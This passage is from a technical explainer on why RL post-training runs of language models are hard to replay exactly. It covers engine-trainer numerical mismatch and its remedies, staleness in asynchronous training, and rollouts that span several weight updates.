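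In a separate test, batch-invariant kernels did not remove the mismatch. These kernels keep an engine's outputs consistent across batch sizes, but they cannot make those outputs match a trainer that uses different code. ServiceNow's successful result also fell short of what replay requires, because it matched the training curves but not the exact bits.

The engineers did not change the training objective until they had fixed the engine, because a correction for off-policy data might have hidden the wrongly defined log-probabilities and made the curves harder to interpret. Other teams have had similar trouble with upgrades. In *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a post on vLLM's forum, a user of the prime-rl library reports that reward curves changed after the upgrade. The user suspected the sampler, but changing the point at which it exported log-probabilities made no apparent difference.

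### Whether the mismatch can ruin a run

The policy gradient, the direction in which the trainer moves the weights, should be an average over responses drawn from the trainer's own policy. In practice the inference engine generates the responses, so the average is biased, though the bias may be too small to matter.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected that this mismatch was to blame after four GRPO runs collapsed. They were training Qwen3-14B-Base to use tools while reasoning, with 1,024 responses per step. Some runs made one update per step and others made four, but in all of them the gradient exploded and the reward fell. Data from older weights cannot explain the failures in the single-update runs, because those runs had none. But all four runs had the mismatch, so they could not show what would have happened without it. Liu, Li and colleagues have since revised their post, limited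 its claims to the runs that support them, and corrected several derivations and readings of the figures.

Thinking Machines tested this more directly by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5-VL model on mathematics in three ways. The run with no correction had a large loss spike around step 318, and its reward collapsed. The second run, which reweighted the data to allow for the mismatch, trained smoothly. Its KL divergence between engine and trainer stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. In the third run, the engine and the trainer gave bitwise identical probabilities, so the divergence was zero, and training was also smooth. This is good evidence that the mismatch contributed to the collapse, although it comes from only one run of each kind.

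*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* has the best-controlled experiments. It compares models trained with ordinary vLLM to models trained with VeXact, an engine built so that its log-probabilities match those of the FSDP trainer bit for bit. The rest of the set-up was the same. The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple algorithm without clipping. It uses each batch for only one update, so staleness could not explain the results.

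With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the VeXact run was again more stable than the vLLM run.

The GRPO experiments show why the two usual ways of handling old probabilities do not solve the mismatch. In recomputation, the trainer computes the old probabilities itself. The importance ratio then compares the trainer's probabilities only with each other, so it does not account for the mismatch, which is still present in the data. Bypass instead uses the probabilities that the engine recorded. These are the correct denominator for the ratio, but the optimizer still improves the trainer's version of the policy, and the improvement may not carry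 over to the engine.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the VeXact run kept a training reward of about 0.93. With recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and was near zero after step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. Standard monitoring would not have shown the first decline under recomputation, because the KL divergence between the trainer's old and new probabilities stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was falling.

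### Compensating for the mismatch

Most remedies leave the two programs as they are and adjust the training objective. Others change the arithmetic.

| Remedy | Effect on the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Truncated importance sampling | Compensates by reweighting tokens or responses |
| Rejection or masking | Compensates by discarding tokens or responses |
| FP16 in engine and trainer | Reduces it |
| Replay of expert routing | Removes the part due to different experts |
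| Identical arithmetic in engine and trainer | Removes it |
| Lower learning rate | Limits its growth during training |

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's term in the GRPO objective by

weight = min(ρ, C), where ρ = (trainer's probability under the old weights) / (engine's probability under the old weights)

This ρ is the mismatch ratio from the first section. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the engine gave it 0.05, ρ is 6, but a cap of C = 2 reduces the weight to 2. A token with a probability of 1 in vLLM and nearly 0 in FSDP gets a weight near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the update. The documentation of verl, a widely used RL library, distinguishes three policies: the one that generated the data, the trainer's copy of the old weights, and the one the trainer is currently updating.

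Correcting each token separately leaves some bias, because the earlier tokens in the response also came from the engine. Multiplying the ratios over the whole response removes the bias, but the product can become enormous or tiny. Li and Liu (2025) derive a bound on the resulting variance that grows exponentially with the length of the response. Truncating the product at the limit C keeps a few responses from dominating the update but brings back some bias.

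Rejection, or masking, discards the worst cases instead. In one version, the trainer weights a response by its ratio if the ratio is at most C and ignores the response otherwise. If C is 3, a response with a ratio of 2.5 gets a weight of 2.5, and one with a ratio of 4 is ignored. This avoids learning from badly mismatched responses, but it also discards any useful information in them.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, tested these corrections on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to reach nearly 100% on such a set. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in verl and 84% in another library, Oat, and then collapsed. Token-level truncation raised the peaks to 82% and 88% but did not prevent the collapse. Masking whole responses kept training stable and reached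 95%, though learning was slow.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* combined token-level truncation with rejection of whole responses, and the resulting run closely followed the VeXact run. Compensation can therefore work very well, but the thresholds are hard to choose because a team without a mismatch-free run for comparison can judge them only by its own reward curve.

Qi and colleagues also object that the correction usually requires an extra forward pass, which adds about 25% to the computation needed for training. They further object that it leaves a "deployment gap", because training optimises the policy as the trainer computes it, but users receive answers from an inference engine.

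The corrections can help teams that want faster rollouts. According to *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a workshop paper by Yao and colleagues, truncation let models trained on 8-bit rollouts perform as well on later tests as those trained on BF16 rollouts. Replaying a run that uses any such correction requires the engine's recorded log-probabilities, because they enter the update directly.

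### Reducing or removing it

Qi and colleagues argue that BF16 is the main cause of the mismatch, and that using FP16 in both programs almost eliminates it. FP16 has three more mantissa bits than BF16, which makes each rounding error smaller. Over whole responses, they measured a mismatch about 24 times smaller with FP16 than with BF16.

The drawback of FP16 is its narrow range: its largest number is about 66,000, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for BF16, and very small gradients can round to zero. Trainers avoid this rounding with loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights. Common training libraries already include loss scaling, so switching to FP16 takes only a few lines of code, although very large models may still produce numbers too big for the format.

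In the test with 1,460 problems, FP16 training reached 99%, and the model scored 39% on AIME 2024, against 34% for the best stable method in BF16. The choice of algorithm made hardly any difference once the engine and the trainer both used FP16. Qi and colleagues also kept the trainer in BF16 and ran only the engine in FP32, which was stable too but made generation almost three times slower.

FP16 reduces the mismatch between the two programs but does not make them bitwise identical. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Precision* that changing the precision did not prevent collapse in their experiments. FP16 may therefore stabilise many runs, but not all, and on its own it does not make any of them replayable.

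Ma and colleagues introduced Rollout Routing Replay, a remedy specific to mixture-of-experts models. The engine records which experts it used for each token in each layer, and the trainer uses the same experts instead of selecting them again. In the example above, the trainer would have to use experts 2 and 7. It still uses its own scores to calculate how much each expert contributes, so that the router can continue to learn.

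Routing replay cut the KL divergence between SGLang and Megatron from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 measured for a dense model. It removes nearly all of the extra mismatch in a mixture-of-experts model but leaves the mismatch that dense models also have. In one set of training runs, plain GRPO collapsed at step 60 and GRPO with truncated importance sampling collapsed at step 105, while GRPO with routing replay was still stable when the experiment ended at step 180. With a different starting model, GRPO with truncated importance sampling also stayed stable to the end. Combining the two methods brought no clear benefit.

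Routing replay appears to help less in two later systems. *Relax* (2026) found that it reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% but did not change how the reward developed during training. *Miles v0.1* (2026) warns that the method may do little in asynchronous training, where other causes of mismatch remain, and leaves it off in its reference run for the model GLM-5.2.

The reported slowdown also varies. Ma and colleagues measured 3.45%, whereas *Relax* reports 32% longer steps in verl and 1.9% in its own system. The records are large. *Miles v0.1* stores a 32-bit integer for every expert chosen, so a 30,000-token response from a model with 48 mixture-of-experts layers and 8 experts per token needs about 46 MB. Besides improving stability, the records help with later replays, which could otherwise send the same tokens through different experts.

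The mismatch disappears completely only when the inference engine and the trainer do identical arithmetic. VeXact achieves this by sharing one model implementation and one set of kernels with the trainer, and by fixing the order of every sum. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes the same approach with TorchTitan as the trainer. The kernels are slower, and engineers have to check every operation in both programs.

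### Is the mismatch really to blame?

One reason to be sceptical is that the errors are tiny and, if their directions are random, should mostly cancel in a gradient averaged over a large batch. Another is that a graph of one run that collapsed and one that did not could reflect chance or selective reporting.

The errors do not cancel completely, because the engine chooses the tokens. Suppose the engine gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the trainer gives each 0.5. The token that the engine rates more highly also turns up more often, and the average δ is

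0.6 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.4 × log(0.5/0.4) = −0.02

The average over sampled tokens is always negative unless the two distributions are the same, so the difference is a systematic bias rather than random noise around zero. The bias is small and does not prove that a run will collapse.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* found a second bias in actual training. Under recomputation, the mismatch shifted the loss contributions of tokens with negative advantages more than those of tokens with positive advantages. In another test, covering the first ten steps of training, updates moved the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens in the wrong direction with vLLM and of none with VeXact.

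The collapses are too consistent to be a fluke of one selected graph, though that explanation would be harder to dismiss if the Thinking Machines experiment were the only evidence. The VeXact researchers repeated their GRPO comparison with three seeds, a second dataset and a Llama model, and VeXact was more stable each time. Qi and colleagues found similar failures in two separate RL libraries. Most of this work is on mathematics, and reducing the mismatch does not always help, as the unchanged rewards in *Relax* show.

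Zhang, Li and colleagues agree that mismatch and collapse occur together but attribute the cause to the optimisation. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, validation accuracy collapsed and the mismatch rose sharply around step 300. Several forms of importance sampling delayed the failure, but only token-level truncation prevented it. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, the mismatch stayed small. They argue that a fixed rounding error would not depend on the size of the updates, and suggest that large, noisy updates move the weights into regions where numerical differences have greater effects.

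Their remedy uses response length as a warning sign. Around step 100, the average response quickly grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They prove an upper bound on the gradient error from the mismatch that grows with the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold. Their schedule waits until about 1.8 times the step where the surge occurs, then repeatedly halves the learning rate until it reaches a tenth of its original value. This stabilised both the 4-billion- and the 8-billion-parameter models they tested.

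These results fit the VeXact experiments better than the paper's framing suggests. A mismatch may distort the updates, which may then move the weights to places where the mismatch is larger. Smaller steps would slow that cycle. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before each collapse. But Zhang, Li and colleagues had no run without a mismatch, so they could not tell whether the noisy updates would have caused a collapse by themselves. In the VeXact comparisons, removing the mismatch kept training stable without any change to the learning rate.

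The mismatch was therefore a cause of failure in those runs, and a lower learning rate could plausibly keep it from doing serious damage.

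## How does asynchronous training make the data depend on timing?

Even with batch-invariant kernels and no training-inference mismatch, a large run could go differently each time. Many recent systems generate and train at the same time on separate GPUs, so the data in each update depends on how fast each part of the system happens to work.

### Waiting for the longest rollout

In synchronous RL, generation and training alternate, so training can't start until the longest rollout in the batch finishes. Conference slides for *AReaL*, an asynchronous system from Tsinghua University and Ant Group, describe a batch in which most prompts take 10 minutes and one takes two hours. Most of the GPUs would be idle for an hour and fifty minutes.

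Real workloads can be just as uneven. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 99th-percentile response in some mathematics and coding tasks is ten times as long as the median, and that generation takes up to 83.1% of the training time in reasoning tasks. Adding GPUs helps little because generating a token takes nearly as long for 8 responses as for 64. The GPU spends most of that time reading from memory, so a GPU with only a few long rollouts left uses little of its computing capacity.

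Asynchronous systems run generation and training on separate GPUs. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which rollout workers (GPUs that run copies of the inference engine) generate continuously and put their scored rollouts in a buffer. The trainer takes a batch as soon as the buffer holds enough rollouts, updates the weights, and sends the new weights to the workers. In this design, three quarters of the GPUs generate and the rest train.

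Fu and colleagues compared this with a synchronous version of the same system. The scores are for AIME 2024 in mathematics and LiveCodeBench in coding.

| Model and task | Hours, synchronous | Hours, asynchronous | Speed-up | Score, synchronous | Score, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, mathematics | 41.0 | 14.8 | 2.8× | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| 7B, mathematics | 57.7 | 25.4 | 2.3× | 63.0 | 63.1 |
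| 14B, coding | 48.8 | 21.9 | 2.2× | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 32B, coding | 51.1 | 31.1 | 1.6× | 61.2 | 61.0 |

The synchronous library verl was somewhat faster than AReaL's synchronous version, and asynchronous AReaL achieved a speed-up of between 1.5 and 2.3 times over verl. Each result comes from a single run.

Laminar, from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, goes further and lets each worker fetch new weights whenever it is ready. In tests on up to 1,024 GPUs, it processed an average of 2.56 times as many tokens per second as verl, and up to 5.49 times as many. The reward rose 1.77 times as fast as with verl for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.59 times as fast for a 32-billion-parameter model. A developer who chose synchronous training could therefore need at least 50% more GPU time to reach the same result.

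### A four-second delay

Suppose we do the same training run twice, with two workers, A and B, that take questions from a shared list. Each worker generates a group of responses to one question, sends the group to the trainer and takes the next question. The trainer closes a batch when three groups have arrived. All kernels are batch-invariant and every request has its own seed, so the same question and weights always give the same responses. In the second run, a slow connection delays one of worker A's groups by four seconds.

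| Group | Worker | Arrives in run 1 | Arrives in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A | 20 s | 20 s |
| Question 2 | B | 30 s | 30 s |
| Question 3 | A | 45 s | 49 s |
| Question 4 | B | 48 s | 48 s |
| First batch | | Questions 1, 2, 3 | Questions 1, 2, 4 |

All four groups are bitwise identical in both runs, but the trainer learns from question 3 in the first run and from question 4 in the second. If every response to question 3 is right and half the responses to question 4 are wrong, the group for question 3 adds nothing to the policy gradient because its advantages are all zero, while the group for question 4 changes the weights.

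The first update therefore produces different weights in the two runs. Once the workers load these weights, the same question with the same seed gets different token scores and, before long, different text. Even if the trainer in the second run uses question 3 in its next batch, the runs still differ, because it computes the gradient from different weights and the optimizer's running averages reflect a different first batch.

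Timing can affect the course of learning as well as the details of a run. In *Cleanba*, Huang, Weng and colleagues (2023) trained agents on Atari games with IMPALA, an older asynchronous algorithm. They then repeated the training with the same settings, except for a one-second pause after each update to imitate a slower trainer. During a 240-step stretch of play, workers received new weights 12 or 13 times without the pause and about once with it. Over ten random seeds, the learning curves with and without the pause differed noticeably.

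Huang and colleagues chose settings that magnify the effect and showed the result for only one game. But the difference persists over ten seeds, so it is more than ordinary variation between runs. It could prevent statistical reproduction as well as exact replay, because a team with slower hardware could copy every published setting and still get a different average curve.

### The timing trace

The result of an asynchronous run is a function of three inputs:

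final weights = F(seed, configuration, timing trace)

The configuration includes the code, data, initial weights and hardware. The timing trace lists every outcome that depended on how long something took. With ordinary kernels, this includes which requests the engine processed together at each token. Batch-invariant kernels make it unnecessary to record those groupings, but the rest of the trace is still needed.

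Timing affects, among other things, which rollouts go into each training batch. Replacing one rollout in a batch changes how much the others influence the update. In the experiments in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), the trainer averages the loss over all tokens in the batch, so a short response counts for less when the others are very long. The trainer also scales down the whole gradient if its size exceeds a limit.

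Timing can affect training even when the batch is fixed. Sheng and colleagues describe systems that start training on the short rollouts in a batch while the long ones are still running. These systems group rollouts into mini-batches in the order they finish, and each mini-batch changes the weights that the next one starts from.

The trace must also record the policy version each worker used. A Laminar worker loads the newest weights when it finishes its current set of rollouts. If one worker finishes just before the trainer publishes version 8 and another just after, the first generates its next rollouts with version 7 and the second with version 8. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a batch that the trainer uses at version 8 although its groups come from versions 5 and 7. Some systems even load new weights in the middle of a rollout.

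Most systems limit how old the data can get, and these limits bring in timing too. AReaL's controller accepts a new request only if

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

where N is the total number of rollouts including the new one, B is the batch size, i is the current policy version and η is the maximum staleness. With B = 100, i = 10 and η = 4, the controller accepts the 1,500th rollout, but the 1,501st has to wait for the next update. The rule counts rollouts and updates instead of seconds. It bounds how far generation can run ahead, but the order in which rollouts finish, and the weights a worker holds when it starts one, still depend on timing.

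PACE, the method that Li and colleagues propose, discards finished rollouts when too many are waiting. If N rollouts are waiting and the target is N*, the share to discard is

(N − N*)/N

and zero if N is below the target. With 150 waiting and a target of 100, it is one third. PACE smooths this share over recent steps and discards the rollouts with the highest staleness scores. If the trainer slows down for a while, more rollouts pile up and PACE throws more of them away, so a temporary slowdown permanently removes data from the run.

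Such filters tend to discard responses to harder questions, because these are usually longer and so are older by the time they finish. When Li and colleagues filtered by plain staleness, the training reward late in the run was higher than in synchronous training, but average accuracy on six mathematics tests was lower, at 39.2% compared with 41.1%. They suggest that the filter had partly shifted training towards easier questions. Similarly, He and colleagues warn that time limits and maximum delays can favour short responses.

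Time limits can also change the text of a rollout. In Li and colleagues' experiments with tools, the model writes programs that a server runs for up to 30 seconds by default. A program that takes 29 seconds on a lightly loaded server might exceed the limit on a busy one, and the model would then continue from an error message instead of a result.

Finally, the trace includes failures and changes to the set of workers, so an exact repeat would need the same failures at the same points. About every five seconds, Laminar looks for workers that have only a few long rollouts left. It moves those rollouts to other workers with the same weights so that the first workers can load newer weights. After a failure, it transfers unfinished rollouts in the same way or waits for a replacement machine. In a test, Sheng and colleagues stopped a machine that hosted two workers. Recovery took about 252 seconds,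 during which the trainer continued with rollouts from the other workers.

### Generation staleness and waiting staleness

Staleness sums up one effect of this timing in a number. Li and colleagues define it for a rollout of T tokens. If version v_t generated token t and the trainer uses the rollout at version j, then

staleness = (1/T) × Σ (j − v_t)

For a rollout that comes entirely from version v, this is simply j − v. Let c be the trainer's version at the moment the rollout finishes. The staleness then splits into two parts:

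staleness = (1/T) × Σ (c − v_t) + (j − c)

Total staleness is the sum of generation staleness, which builds up while the worker writes the response, and waiting staleness, which builds up while the finished rollout sits in the buffer. If a worker starts a rollout with version 5 of the model, finishes it when the trainer has reached version 7, and the trainer uses it at version 8, the generation staleness is 2, the waiting staleness is 1 and the total is 3.

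Generation staleness depends on response length and trainer speed, whereas waiting staleness depends on the backlog of rollouts. In one of Li and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-8B, the workers produced rollouts faster than the trainer could use them, so waiting staleness kept rising, while generation staleness stayed fairly steady. The extra rollouts made the data older without speeding up training, because the trainer was already fully occupied.

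Sheng and colleagues report that staleness in Laminar is typically under 3 for a 7-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, and that it never exceeded 4 in their experiments. These figures are low partly because of how they count staleness. The count stops when a rollout finishes, so it excludes updates made while the finished rollout waits to be used for training. It also rises by only one per training iteration, and each iteration in their experiments contains 16 updates. Counted in individual updates, as in the maximum of 15 for *DeepSeek-R1*, a staleness of 3 in Laminar is 48. AReaL also counts whole training steps, each with several updates, and by default allows a staleness of 4 in coding and 8 in mathematics.

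### How much staleness training tolerates

Fu and colleagues tested different limits on staleness with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model scored 42.0 on AIME 2024 when trained synchronously. With ordinary PPO, the score fell to 40.0 at a maximum staleness of 2 and to 23.3 at a maximum of 4.

AReaL handles stale data by clipping the change in a token's probability since the start of the training step, rather than since the token was generated. In the first section's example, a token's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.30. With stale data, that rise can happen before the batch arrives, and ordinary clipping then excludes the token from the start if its advantage is positive. In AReaL, the clipped ratio starts at 0.30/0.30, or 1, so the token still contributes to the update. A separate factor of 0.30/0.20 corrects for the age of the data.

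With this objective, the model scored 42.2 at a maximum staleness of 4, 41.0 at 8 and 36.9 with no limit, so the objective does not fully correct for staleness. The exact scores should be treated with caution because Fu and colleagues ran each setting only once. Ordinary PPO scored higher at a maximum of 8 (35.7) than at 4 (23.3), which suggests that chance had a large effect. All the runs used the same seed, but that does not hold everything else constant in an asynchronous run.

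The learning rate matters as much as the number of updates. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied both, without any correction for stale data. The workers received new weights every S updates, so the staleness rose from 0 to S − 1 and then returned to 0. The study trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and both models gave the same results. The table shows the number of updates before the reward collapsed.

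| Updates between transfers (S) | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run stayed stable when S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and every run collapsed when the product was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling S therefore roughly halves the highest safe learning rate. Longer runs of the 3-billion-parameter model narrowed the boundary to between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, because a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸ with S at 32 was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

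The product matters because the workers' weights fall behind by the sum of the steps the trainer has taken since the last transfer. The optimizer normalises those steps, so their size depends mainly on the learning rate. Song and colleagues prove, under some assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves, that the resulting error in the update is at most proportional to the product. The proof does not show that this error leads to collapse, and to show that they need a further model, in which stale data keeps pushing the weights in the direction they are already moving.

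Within the unstable region, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates before collapse was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, whatever the value of S. Halving the learning rate within that region therefore doubled the number of updates before collapse but did not prevent it. A run that has improved for 200 updates may still collapse at 320. Qwen3-8B, which was tested only with S at 16, followed the same pattern with a constant twice as large.

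The numbers are neat partly because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the workers received new weights. They also ran most settings with a single seed, though three seeds for the 3-billion-parameter model at S = 32 gave the same collapse times. Their analysis leaves out queueing delays, which make staleness vary with load in a real system. A run configured close to the boundary might therefore stay stable one time and collapse another time with the same seed, although they did not test this.

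PACE reduces the harm from stale data by filtering responses with a staleness score. The score counts staleness from waiting in full, but discounts staleness from generation if newer weights still give the early part of the response similar probabilities. This helps keep long responses that are old but still resemble what the current policy would write. In Li and colleagues' main mathematics experiment, average accuracy was 41.1% with synchronous training, 36.3% with unfiltered asynchronous training, and 41.3% with asynchronous training and PACE. On six GPUs, an update took 97 seconds with synchronous training, 26 with asynchronous training, and 28 with PACE added.

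He et al. keep the stale rollouts but limit their weight. Their method computes the importance ratio of each whole response and averages the ratios over the group. If the average exceeds 1 + ε, it multiplies the group's contribution by (1 + ε)/average. With ε at 0.2 and an average of 2.4, the group counts half as much, and its responses keep the same weights relative to each other. In tests with fixed delays and in a simulated asynchronous system, this method gave the best results among the stable methods when delays were large.

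These methods let training tolerate stale data, but they do not make a run repeatable. Two runs with different timing might both reach 41% and still have different weights, rollouts and unwanted behaviors. PACE even makes the trace longer, because what it discards depends on the backlog.

### Fixing the schedule in advance

A system can prevent timing from affecting the data by deciding beforehand which policy version generates each rollout and which update uses it. If one part is late, the parts that need its output wait.

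Cleanba, the platform that Huang and colleagues built for Atari games, passes data and weights through two queues that each hold one item. A worker must receive the weights before it starts its next set of rollouts, and the trainer must receive the data before its next update. After the first few steps, the trainer always learns from data that the second-latest policy generated. A one-second pause would therefore slow the run without changing which data it uses.

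With the same settings, Cleanba produced consistent learning curves on one GPU and on eight, while the curves from moolib, another asynchronous platform, could differ considerably. Huang and colleagues claim that Cleanba's curves are reproducible and the composition of its data is deterministic, but not that training is bitwise identical.

Cleanba loses little time to waiting because each set of rollouts has a fixed number of game steps, so the workers finish at about the same time. Language-model responses vary much more in length. The closest equivalent for language models is the one-step pipeline, in which the workers generate a complete batch with the previous version while the trainer learns from the batch before it. Sheng and colleagues built such a pipeline to compare its speed with Laminar's, not to make runs replayable. Laminar was 1.98 times as fast on average and up to 4.09 times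 as fast, though some of that gain comes from Laminar's other improvements.

A longer gap would reduce the waiting. Suppose an update takes two minutes and the longest rollout in each batch takes ten. A one-step pipeline that generates one batch at a time needs ten minutes per update, and the trainer is idle for eight of them. If each rollout had five updates to finish, and the workers could overlap their batches, the longest one would finish just in time. But every rollout would then be five updates old, including those that took only a minute. The workers would have to run several policy versions at once, and the learning rate might have to be lower. A failed machine would still stop the run until a replacement had regenerated its rollouts exactly.

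Even with a fixed schedule, regenerating the rollouts exactly would require batch-invariant kernels, because the schedule determines which rollouts enter an update but not which requests the engine processes together while generating them.

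## What happens when one rollout spans several weight updates?

The longest rollouts often take longer than a weight update, so a system that finishes every rollout with the weights it started with has to either wait or train on stale data. Many systems instead switch to newer weights partway through a rollout. The text then comes from several policy versions, so no single checkpoint can regenerate it.

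### Partial rollouts

A partial rollout stops before the response is complete and continues later. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a version that limits how many tokens the engine may generate for a response in one iteration:

1. The engine generates until the response ends or reaches the limit.
2. The system saves an unfinished response in a replay buffer.
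3. The trainer updates the weights.
4. In the next iteration, the engine loads the new weights and continues the saved response.

With a limit of 4,000 tokens per iteration, a 10,000-token response takes three iterations. The engine generates only the current segment each time, because the earlier ones are already in the buffer.

The trainer can also leave some segments out of the loss. If it uses only the last segment, every token in the loss comes from the same policy version, and the older text serves as context, like a longer question. But the reward for the whole answer then affects only how the model writes the ending.

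A token limit cuts a given response at the same place every time, which helps with replay. Some systems instead cut according to time or the progress of other rollouts. *APRIL* (2025) needs 256 responses per step but requests 512, and stops generating once 256 are complete. A slow GPU can therefore change which responses the system interrupts. *KLong* (2026) trains agents on tasks that can take about 12 hours. It sets a time limit, such as two hours, and starts rollouts for the next iteration while still evaluating the current ones. Unfinished rollouts carry over.

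### In-flight weight updates

With in-flight updates, the engine changes its weights while it is generating. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, describe two processes that run at the same time. The generating process repeats this loop:

1. Send finished responses to the trainer's queue.
2. Start new ones, so that the number in progress stays constant.
3. If the trainer has new weights, pause briefly and load them.
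4. Generate the next tokens of every response in progress.

Meanwhile the trainer sends out its weights, takes a batch from the queue, makes one update and starts again. In the main experiments, 48 GPUs each generated 64 responses at a time, so one update could change the policy partway through 3,072 responses, each at a different token.

With in-flight updates, the start of a long response comes from older weights than its end. In the previous section's example, a fixed schedule with no waiting made every rollout five updates old. In-flight updates would leave only the first tokens of the longest rollouts that old when those rollouts finished.

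Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, using 128 H100 GPUs. They compared PipelineRL with conventional training, which alternates between generating data for several updates and making those updates. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as conventional training with 32 updates per round. They chose 32 because training diverged with 64.

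The twofold gain is partly an estimate. Piché and colleagues imitated conventional training inside PipelineRL, then used measurements on fewer machines to calculate how fast an efficient implementation would have been. The final model did about as well as comparable ones. It scored 84.6% on MATH500 and 19.8% on AIME 2024, while Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the same model, scored about 82% and 20%.

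The method also works on larger models. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes using in-flight updates to train a 106-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on up to 512 GPUs. Whenever the trainer had new weights, the engines paused to load them, then resumed the responses they had been generating.

### Old keys and values

After a weight update in the middle of a rollout, the key-value cache still holds entries computed with the old weights. When the engine resumes, it can keep the cache or recompute it with the new weights.

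To recompute the cache, the engine runs the new weights over the question and the whole response so far. It then samples each later token from the distribution the new weights give after that text, apart from rounding error. The amount of recomputation grows with the length of the response and the number of updates. If an 8,000-token response has updates after tokens 3,000 and 6,500, the engine must reprocess 9,500 response tokens. It can process them in parallel, which is much faster than generating them, but it has to do this for every response in progress. Sheng and colleagues report that AReaL recomputes its caches and count this among the reasons AReaL is slower than Laminar.

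Keeping the cache avoids this work, but the new weights then generate the next token using keys and values that the old weights computed. No saved checkpoint would produce the resulting next-token distribution by itself. Later tokens are also affected, because above the first layer a token's keys and values depend on what the layers below read from the cache. Even the entries that the new weights add therefore differ from those they would compute with a fresh cache.

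PipelineRL keeps the old cache after each weight update. To test the effect, Piché and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every update and generated responses of up to 2,048 tokens, moving to the next checkpoint about every 64 tokens. They did this from three starting points in training and measured the KL divergence between the mixture of policies and the newest policy. Keeping the old cache gave only slightly higher divergence than recomputing it. With either method, divergence was much lower than for responses generated entirely with old weights.

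This is reasonable evidence that an old cache does little harm in short responses. But the test covered at most 32 updates and 2,048 tokens, whereas Senghaas and colleagues describe rollouts of many tens of thousands of tokens. And even a small divergence can prevent exact replay.

### One rollout from three policy versions

Suppose version 5 generates the first 3,000 tokens of an 8,000-token rollout. Version 6 continues to token 6,500, version 7 writes the rest, and the engine recomputes its cache at each change. Write π₅(t) for the probability that version 5 gives to token t after the question and all the earlier tokens. The probability of the whole rollout is

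[π₅(1) × … × π₅(3,000)] × [π₆(3,001) × … × π₆(6,500)] × [π₇(6,501) × … × π₇(8,000)]

This product is a proper probability distribution over responses and is the behaviour policy for this rollout, even though no single version of the weights defines it.

A system that labels the rollout with its last version would use π₇ for all 8,000 tokens. The error in the log-probability is

Σ (t = 1 to 3,000) [log π₇(t) − log π₅(t)] + Σ (t = 3,001 to 6,500) [log π₇(t) − log π₆(t)]

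The last 1,500 tokens add nothing to the error, but the other 6,500 are assigned the wrong probability. The differences in log-probability tend to be negative because the older versions chose those tokens. If they average −0.0004 in the first sum and −0.0001 in the second, the total is −1.2 − 0.35 = −1.55. The system would then calculate the rollout's probability as only about a fifth of its true value.

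The wrong label also changes individual importance ratios. Suppose version 5 drew a token with probability 0.20, version 7 would give it 0.30, and the trainer, now at version 8, gives it 0.33. The correct ratio is 0.33/0.20, or 1.65. If the token is wrongly labeled as version 7's, the ratio is 0.33/0.30, or 1.10. When the advantage is positive and ε is 0.2, GRPO's clipping should stop the token from contributing to the gradient, but with the wrong ratio it still contributes.

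If the engine keeps its cache, π₆ and π₇ in the product stand for the version 6 and 7 weights running on a cache partly filled by older versions, rather than for the ordinary policies. Recomputing the probabilities requires repeating the whole sequence of weight changes, because a single pass with each checkpoint would give different numbers.

Generating the same 8,000 tokens again requires all of the following:

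| Requirement | In this example |
|---|---|
| Switch positions | After tokens 3,000 and 6,500 |
| Weights | Complete copies of versions 5, 6 and 7 |
| Cache policy | Whether the engine kept or recomputed the cache at each switch |
| Sampler state | The seed and the position in the random sequence, with the temperature and any filters |
| Arithmetic | Batch-invariant kernels, or the same batches and kernel choices as before |

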